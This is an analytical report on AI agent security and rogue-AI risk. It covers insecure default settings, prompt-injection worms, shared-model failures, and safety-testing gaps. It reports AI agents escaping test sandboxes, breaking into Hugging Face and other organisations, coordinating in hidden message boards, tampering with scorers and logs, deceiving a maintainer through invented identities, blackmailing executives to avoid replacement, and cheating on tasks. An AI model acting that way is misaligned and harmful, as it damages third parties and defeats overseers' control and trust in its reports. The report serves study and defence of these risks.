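| Files | Number | Sandbox on | Commands restricted | Login at the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of users' settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
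| All valid files, including templates | 82 | 0 | 3 | 51 |

The researchers think the owners of the 29 backups with a login had considered security but protected the wrong thing. A login keeps strangers from connecting to the gateway, but it doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already accepted. A simpler explanation is that OpenClaw's setup program creates a login token and leaves the sandbox off by default, so many of these owners may have made no decision about either.

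People who publish their settings are not a random sample of owners. They know how to use GitHub, and many probably want to teach others or show off a setup, so they may understand the options better than most. But security-minded owners may keep their files private, which would make the sample look less secure than owners as a whole. Many of the files are templates, which may never have been used to run an agent, or may have thousands of copies. A published file may leave out protections the owner set up elsewhere, such as a separate virtual machine.

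If the 82 owners were a random sample, finding no sandboxes would still be compatible with roughly 4% of all owners using one, though it would be very surprising if half did. The survey is good evidence that the sandbox was rare among owners who share their settings, and weaker evidence about everyone else. It predates OpenClaw 2.0, but that version still leaves the sandbox off by default.

Some owners try the stricter settings and then give them up. One owner reported on GitHub that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to a looser setting.

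### Worms outside the laboratory

By late 2026, there appeared to be no well-documented case of a self-spreading attack moving through many people's agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also built a local copy of the site and tried the method they had used to develop messages for private conversations. It produced none that spread successfully there, because agents were more suspicious of public posts and unrelated posts diluted the message.

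OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections in June 2026 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack its other models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one that made an agent include the attacker's text in its reply to an email, where the recipient's agent might read it. OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations, and its examples show a single agent copying the text, not text spreading from one agent to another.

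The closest real event came early in the year, when an attacker compromised a software package called cline so that it also installed OpenClaw with full access. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, reports that the compromised package reached about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. It was not quite a worm, as Lemmer-Webber notes, because all the victims got the software from the same source. But their failures were as correlated as if the machines had infected each other, and a skill marketplace could distribute a malicious add-on in the same way.

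Predictions of a real worm have been frequent. In March, Lemmer-Webber expected one within months. In October, *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that worms able to take over home networks might be months away. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a different kind of worm, a laboratory prototype built by researchers that uses AI to attack computers and learns as it spreads.

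Miessler suggests in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers may be waiting until more people have agents reading their mail. This is plausible, since a worm that depends on agents meeting each other spreads poorly while agents are rare. But we would also see few worms if they were hard to build. The Moltbook results give some support to this second explanation, at least for agents that treat strangers' messages with suspicion.

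### When agents share a model

Agents can also fail together because they use the same model, even if their owners have chosen different settings. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with forecasting questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents using the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone.

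Using models from different makers may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But that measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because it subtracts the outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such figure depends on what the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the study includes.

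Forecasting errors are also only a rough guide to security, because models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to some attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action-based messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. (Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes both Claude models.) A mix of models would slow down a worm that works on only some of them. It would have helped much less against AgentWorm's malicious skills, which succeeded at least 87% of the time on four of the five models.

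If most agents depend on a few providers, a fault at one provider can affect thousands of offices that have nothing else in common. An outage would stop all their agents at the same time, and a model update that made agents more willing to follow instructions in emails would make them all less secure at once. The owners would not have changed any settings, and many would not know about the update.

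The same dependence lets a provider fix a problem for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses that the company can fix before a model's wider release. Customers get the fix by using the new model. If a thousand owners each had to edit a configuration file, it would take much longer, and some would never do it. Relying on a few providers is therefore reasonable for a small office, as long as the provider finds the flaw before an attacker does.

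Shared models are more of a problem when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 agents using different methods, warns that a common model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends combining several models with ordinary software that doesn't rely on a model. If the surveyors use one agent to prepare payments and another on the same model to check them, both may accept the same forged invoice. A few lines of code that compare the invoice's bank account with the one on file would reject it, however convincing it looked.

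## Comparison with rogue-AI scenarios

In most of the failures described so far, the agent was working for its owner or for an attacker who had fooled it. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its operators do not want and resists or escapes their control, so it could cause harm without any attacker. The evidence for this danger came mostly from theory and staged tests until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

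### The case for worrying about rogue AI

Worries about rogue AI usually start with companies' efforts to build systems that can plan and act for long periods without supervision, and that may become better than people at most kinds of work. Training rewards a model for behaviour that scores well, but developers can't fully specify what they want or check what the model has learned to aim for. A model might therefore learn an aim that earned high scores in training but leads to harm elsewhere.

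In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. By the same logic, almost any aim gives a system reasons to gather money, computers and access. If the system is capable enough, people may be unable to take back control.

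This argument assumes that training produces aims stable enough to guide a system across many situations, and that such a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Both assumptions are disputed. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "loss of control" for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The experts saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but judged that the systems of the time could not cause such a situation. They disagreed widely about how likely it was to happen in the future. The report came out five months before the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

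### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to show that it can exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its customers get to see what the models could do without them.

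OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. The test included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They left messages for each other in an internal service meant for downloading software. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board. On July 8, some agents used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, where they found credentials that other people had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

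OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. Agents in training had started leaving notes for one another in May. On June 27, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the download service offline on July 5, after agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company blocked the known routes out and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but a day later agents had found a new one. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, almost a week after the break-in.

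Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. About 1,200 agents had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra found that 700 of them worked together on the attack, as quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

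The agents worked out a general cheat for any ExploitGym task within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, whereas Cotra had expected to find that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. The agents then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI also found attempts to deceive the scorer, but little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

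### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

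| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, including several hundred rows of live data | recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | a public software registry, where it published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems, and then a security company's infrastructure | considered that the registry might be real, then decided it was simulated |
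| Unreleased research model | one company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic attributes the incidents more to failures in its test set-up than to failures in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people intend), and it found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own. This explanation serves Anthropic's interests, but it fits the research model's behaviour well and Mythos 5's fairly well. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic points out that only its newest model stopped, which would be consistent with improvement, though three unplanned incidents can't establish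 a trend.

Claude got in mostly through weak passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

### Rebellion, bad containment or bad instructions

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her own view, not METR's, that the OpenAI incident was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

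Many security specialists read the same events differently. Sancho (2026), a researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that the models had no malicious intent and only pursued the objectives people had given them. Sancho considers the important question to be what an agent can reach and with which permissions. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face case more a containment story than an attacker story.

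Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The word makes it easy to overlook the choices of OpenAI's staff, who gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, gave many of them the same credentials, and let a test continue after an alert. But Techdirt does not dismiss the danger, and its headline also mentions researchers' calls to slow AI development.

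Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, made a broader version of this objection in a 2025 article on digital governance and artificial general intelligence, a concept he considers too poorly defined to guide policy. In his view, machines get their goals and power from people and institutions, who can regulate particular uses of AI as they do other technology.

The security specialists are right that better containment would have prevented most of the damage. But the fact that the agents pursued an assigned goal is weak evidence against the rogue-AI argument, because Russell's coffee robot also pursues an assigned goal. According to that argument, a system with an ordinary goal will get around controls that stand in its way, as OpenAI's agents did. The incidents provide no evidence that the agents had a lasting aim beyond the test, and OpenAI describes the attack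 as a byproduct of trying to pass the test.

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to explain as a containment problem. During a hacking test, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities to win a real maintainer's approval and, when someone challenged it publicly, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the agents in these tests ran on models from both companies. AISI had never seen a test agent use social engineering against real people.

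A third group thinks rogue-AI scenarios and accidents with ordinary agents have the same root cause. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* compares agents to genies that grant a wish as worded rather than as meant. Its examples are the PocketOS deletion, the Hugging Face attack, and an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. It proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that an AI that obeys badly specified goals may be more dangerous than one that rebels.

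The view that agents misunderstand what users want explains the deletions and the test incidents better than either of the other views, but it doesn't explain many of the problems with default settings, such as a stranger taking over a server that has no login.

Ordinary security flaws could still make a rogue AI more dangerous. OpenAI's agents used credentials that strangers had left on the internet, and Claude exploited weak passwords. An AI that escaped its developer's control would find the same weaknesses, including tens of thousands of exposed agents with access to other people's files and accounts.

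### The European Commission's response

European regulators don't have to decide whether the agents had goals. On July 31, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was talking to both companies. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

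Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off, so a broad exemption would leave the setting in which both incidents happened outside the Act.

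OpenAI also faces questions about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the European Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not give the date. The AI Act requires companies to report such incidents without undue delay, and Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this one for many months.

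### Blackmail in a staged office

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, tested how 16 models from several developers behave when their instructions or their future conflict with an employer's plans. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

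Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even if the company's plans didn't conflict with their assigned goal.

The experiment shows that those models could choose to cause serious harm without an attacker or an instruction to do so. The results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in an office, because the researchers deliberately closed off most harmless options and placed the compromising email where the model would read it. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

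The blackmail experiment is also weak evidence about lasting goals. In most versions, the researchers had supplied the goal. Models are trained on many stories about threatened machines, so a model might continue this one in the expected way without a stable goal of surviving. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that the model did more than continue an obvious fiction, but a model's statements about what it believes are not fully reliable.

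### How often newer agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines results from Gray Swan's page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which lists more of them.

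| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and cheating rates among Google's models alone ranged from 8% to 63%. Current models therefore don't all cheat often, and a customer can avoid much of the cheating by choosing a different model.

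Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its four categories of catastrophic risk, but some of the scenarios are much more mundane. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This could be overeager behaviour or an honest mistake, and the score is the same either way because it depends only on what the agent did.

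InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. This gives some support to the claim that training can produce a general tendency nobody intended, though a tendency to cheat is still far from a plan to escape human control.

Cheating is more common in hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI says the models afterwards described their actions as wrong less than half the time, but thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. These rates don't show that OpenAI's later models improved, because Gray Swan used different tasks.

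Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

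The habit carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again when they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The agents might have learned a lasting preference from the example, or concluded that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The second explanation is simpler, but either would be a problem for a company that runs hundreds of agents together.

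### How the two risks compare

The table compares insecure agents, including those that cause accidents, with a rogue AI that people can't bring back under control.

| | Insecure agents | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | regular incidents, with no reliable rate | no known case of lasting loss of control; partial cases in tests |
| Severity | mostly small losses, sometimes thousands of people | up to human extinction, if the argument is right |
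| Reversibility | often good for files and payments, poor for leaked data | poor or none in the worst cases |
| Evidence | real victims and tests that others can repeat | theory, staged tests and a few incidents |
| Remedies | logins, sandboxes, narrow permissions, updates | strong isolation, monitoring, and training that changes what a model does |

Everyday misbehaviour is usually minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. About 79% involved either a recoverable loss or no real damage, while 121 (3.4%) described irreversible or critical harm. These figures are rough because the collectors did not verify the reports and a model assigned the ratings. Like Cyera's collection of accidents, the reports also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

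More serious behaviour also occurs inside AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the information. These cases are better documented than users' posts, but they come from companies that test unreleased models and watch them closely. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security executives whose firms sell help with such problems. They note that most businesses use agents under very different conditions, but one of them, Kristin Lowery of Optiv, still called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern".

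Some remedies reduce both risks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' attempts to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of the original rate when the agents ran with Codex's instructions and runtime. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Settings can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour even when no attacker is involved.

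Other remedies help with only one of the two risks. A password on the surveying office's agent keeps strangers out but doesn't affect the agent's own behavior. Better training may make an agent less likely to cheat, but a stranger with full access could still use it to read the payroll. Sandboxes help with both risks until a model is capable enough to escape, as OpenAI's agents did.

### An expected-loss example

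Whether insecure agents or rogue AI looks like the bigger risk depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe. A risk's expected loss is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. The dollar figures in this example are invented.

Suppose insecure agents cause $20 billion of damage every year. A rogue-AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world produces in a year, and has a yearly probability of p. The expected losses are equal when

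p × $100 trillion = $20 billion,

so p = 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000 each year. Above that, rogue AI is the larger expected loss.

Money isn't always best spent on the larger risk. Suppose $1 billion spent on safer settings would prevent 10% of the ordinary damage, saving $2 billion. Suppose also that the same amount spent on preventing rogue AI would lower its probability, p, by a hundredth of its value, for example from 1% to 0.99%.

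| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss from rogue AI | Saved by $1 billion spent on rogue AI | Saved by $1 billion spent on safer settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $1 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| 0.02% | $20 billion | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.2% | $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

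If the probability of a rogue-AI scenario is 0.1%, the risk from rogue AI is five times as large as the risk from default settings, but making the settings safer is still a better use of the money. The value of a measure that reduces both risks, such as a stronger sandbox, would include the savings from both.

The probability p cannot be estimated from past catastrophes, because there have been none. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports estimates collected in 2022 from people with a strong forecasting record and from specialists. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 0.005% and 0.04% a year. In the example, the expected loss from insecure agents is larger than that from rogue AI under the forecasters' estimate, but smaller under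 the specialists'. Both groups made their estimates before today's agents existed.

The result is just as sensitive to the damage figure. Extinction would be far worse than losing one year's output, and if the loss were ten times larger, even the forecasters' estimate would rank rogue AI first. Someone who counts all future generations could set the loss so high that almost any probability above zero would justify any cost. Techdirt jokingly filed its article under "Pascal's-AI-wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. The usual objection to this reasoning is that any sufficiently terrible story would then outweigh well-documented harm. This objection is a good reason to distrust extreme values in the example, but it doesn't apply to someone who has reasons to put p at 1%.

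### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Critics of the rogue-AI argument often say that it distracts from harm AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits.

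The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which one worry displaces the other.

The experiments don't test whether work on rogue AI crowds out work on agent security, which is the effect that matters most here. People can worry about both risks at once, but an engineer who spends a week containing an unreleased model can't spend that week making a default configuration safer. The surveys also didn't ask about the settings of AI agents, and a few headlines may have less effect than years of coverage. Researchers would have to track budgets, staff time or laws to test for this kind of crowding out.

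The response to the 2026 incidents provides a little evidence that fear of rogue AI can lead to ordinary security work. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which are also concerns with ordinary agents. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes tighter network access, stronger isolation and better alerts. But much of that work protects OpenAI's own research systems. The surveying office would benefit only if the maker of its agent added similar protections to the product and switched them on.

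## Whether safety testing lags behind deployment

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation, a planned test of whether a model or product behaves dangerously or can be made to. Although OpenAI was testing its models in this case, many people complain that AI companies release products faster than they can test them. Stanford HAI, a university institute, makes a more general version of this complaint in its 2026 annual report on AI, writing that evaluation methods, among other things, are "struggling to match the pace of the technology itself".

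Safety testing can lag behind deployment in several ways. Makers might not test their agents at all, or might test them only after release. They might test something different from what customers install. Or they might do all the testing themselves, so that nobody else can check the results. Evidence for one of these problems isn't evidence for the others. A company could test a model for a year and then ship it in a product with the sandbox off, in which case the testing would do little to protect customers.

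### Whether makers test their agents

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic public record of what makers disclose about their agents. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, make changes with tools it chose itself and handle varied tasks. It also had to be usable without programming skills, and either be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. The 30 agents are 12 chat products such as Claude Code, 5 browser agents such as Comet, and 13 business platforms such as Copilot Studio. The index does not include OpenClaw, which was five weeks old at the cut-off date of December 31, 2025.

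Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demos, and ran no tests of their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists the eight fields that concerned safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and known incidents.

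| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Some internal safety results | 5 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |

The four system cards cover ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere, the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having their own cards, so the count depends on what qualifies as a system card. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, these four were the only ones whose makers disclosed any agent-specific safety tests.

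Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. This slightly overstates the gap, because a blank under "known incidents" may mean that there were none. Only eight agents had incidents on record, so this could explain up to 22 of the blanks. Without that field, about 54% of the entries are still blank. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, including known incidents.

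A maker that discloses nothing may still have tested its agent. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Some companies may show results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm run a penetration test (a simulated break-in) on its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results.

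Makers also had four weeks to correct their entries before publication. Only 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments. A company with good test results could easily have mentioned them, so the low response rate is evidence that many had few to report, but it is weak evidence because companies ignore emails from academics for many other reasons.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found limited safety information in its first edition. The index can't show whether disclosure has improved since, because the second edition used different selection rules and kept only nine of the original fields unchanged. The second edition also predates everything makers published in 2026.

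The largest developers test their agents for safety, but for most other developers, customers have no way to find out whether the agents were tested.

### Before or after release

Large developers usually test a model before releasing it to the public. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has used outside pre-release evaluations since GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

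These tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. An agent that goes beyond its authorised tasks would be a bad fit for an office that runs commands without approval prompts.

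OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release of a leading model because of its own tests is the best single piece of evidence that safety testing doesn't generally lag behind deployment. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month and later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, as one would expect if the delay had been useful. But one shelved model doesn't show how strict OpenAI's standard is, because outsiders don't know how close earlier models came to failing it.

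Safety testing can come late even when it happens before a model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, a saved version of the model, shortly before launch. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, argues that testing at this stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

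Two events in July 2026 illustrate Apollo's point. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, that covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release checkpoints. Two days later, agents in OpenAI's hacking test, which used Sol and an unreleased model, began breaking into Hugging Face. Apollo didn't necessarily miss anything it should have found, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the hacking test and Apollo was studying other behaviour. Apollo also had an interest in its argument, because it wanted to work inside AI companies. Seven weeks after publishing the argument, it signed an agreement to do so at OpenAI.

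Most public testing of agent products has come after release. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ServiceNow's agents, Comet and OpenClaw when customers were already using them. This record is biased, because flaws that makers catch before launch rarely become public. But some of the flaws found after release didn't take advanced research to discover. Mage AI's official installation package put a control page with no login on the internet, and anyone at the company who had installed it the way customers do could have noticed.

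### How long an evaluation takes

Before version 2.0, OpenClaw released a new version about every 2.2 days. Outside assessments of AI developers take much longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by a non-profit research lab, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six.

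| Assessment | Length | OpenClaw releases in that time, at its earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 6 days | 3 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 19 |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 36 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | about 55 |

None of these assessments covered OpenClaw, and many of OpenClaw's releases were probably small. The table shows only that an equally thorough study of OpenClaw would describe a version most users had already replaced.

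Models change less often, but assessments of them also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Also in May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By June, Anthropic had a newer model, Fable 5.

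Faster progress makes the delay matter more. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, models improve as much during an eleven-week assessment as they used to in about five months. The estimate is very uncertain, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

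One response is to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each launch, which is how METR designed its February exercise. Another is to automate the simpler tests. Before every release, a maker could run a set of attacks like the 16 that Pirch and colleagues used. Finding out whether a model hides its intentions may take weeks of expert work, but anyone can check in minutes whether a fresh installation runs commands without asking. A fast release schedule therefore doesn't justify leaving default settings untested.

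### The tested model and the shipped product

An agent can be unsafe even if its model did well in safety tests, because several other parts of the agent can change the result. Customers who read the model's test results may wrongly assume that any agent using it is safe.

An agent's tools and permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was able to do so only because it found a token that allowed it to delete volumes. Memory lets a harmful instruction act long after it arrives, so a test that ends after one conversation could miss it. AgentWorm, for example, saved itself and waited for a restart. A test that uses only injected text could also miss the risk from add-ons. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injected text but caused harm in most runs with a malicious add-on.

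The runtime can also make a model safer. OpenAI's agents almost stopped trying to break into outside systems when they ran with Codex's instructions and runtime, so testing the model without them would have greatly overstated how dangerous Codex was.

Three sets of results from 2026 system cards show what developers test:

- Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 covered several environments, with and without extra safeguards. The model resisted injection far better in a restricted coding environment than when it operated a computer through its screen.
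- The low injection rate for Claude Fable 5 applies to coding agents.
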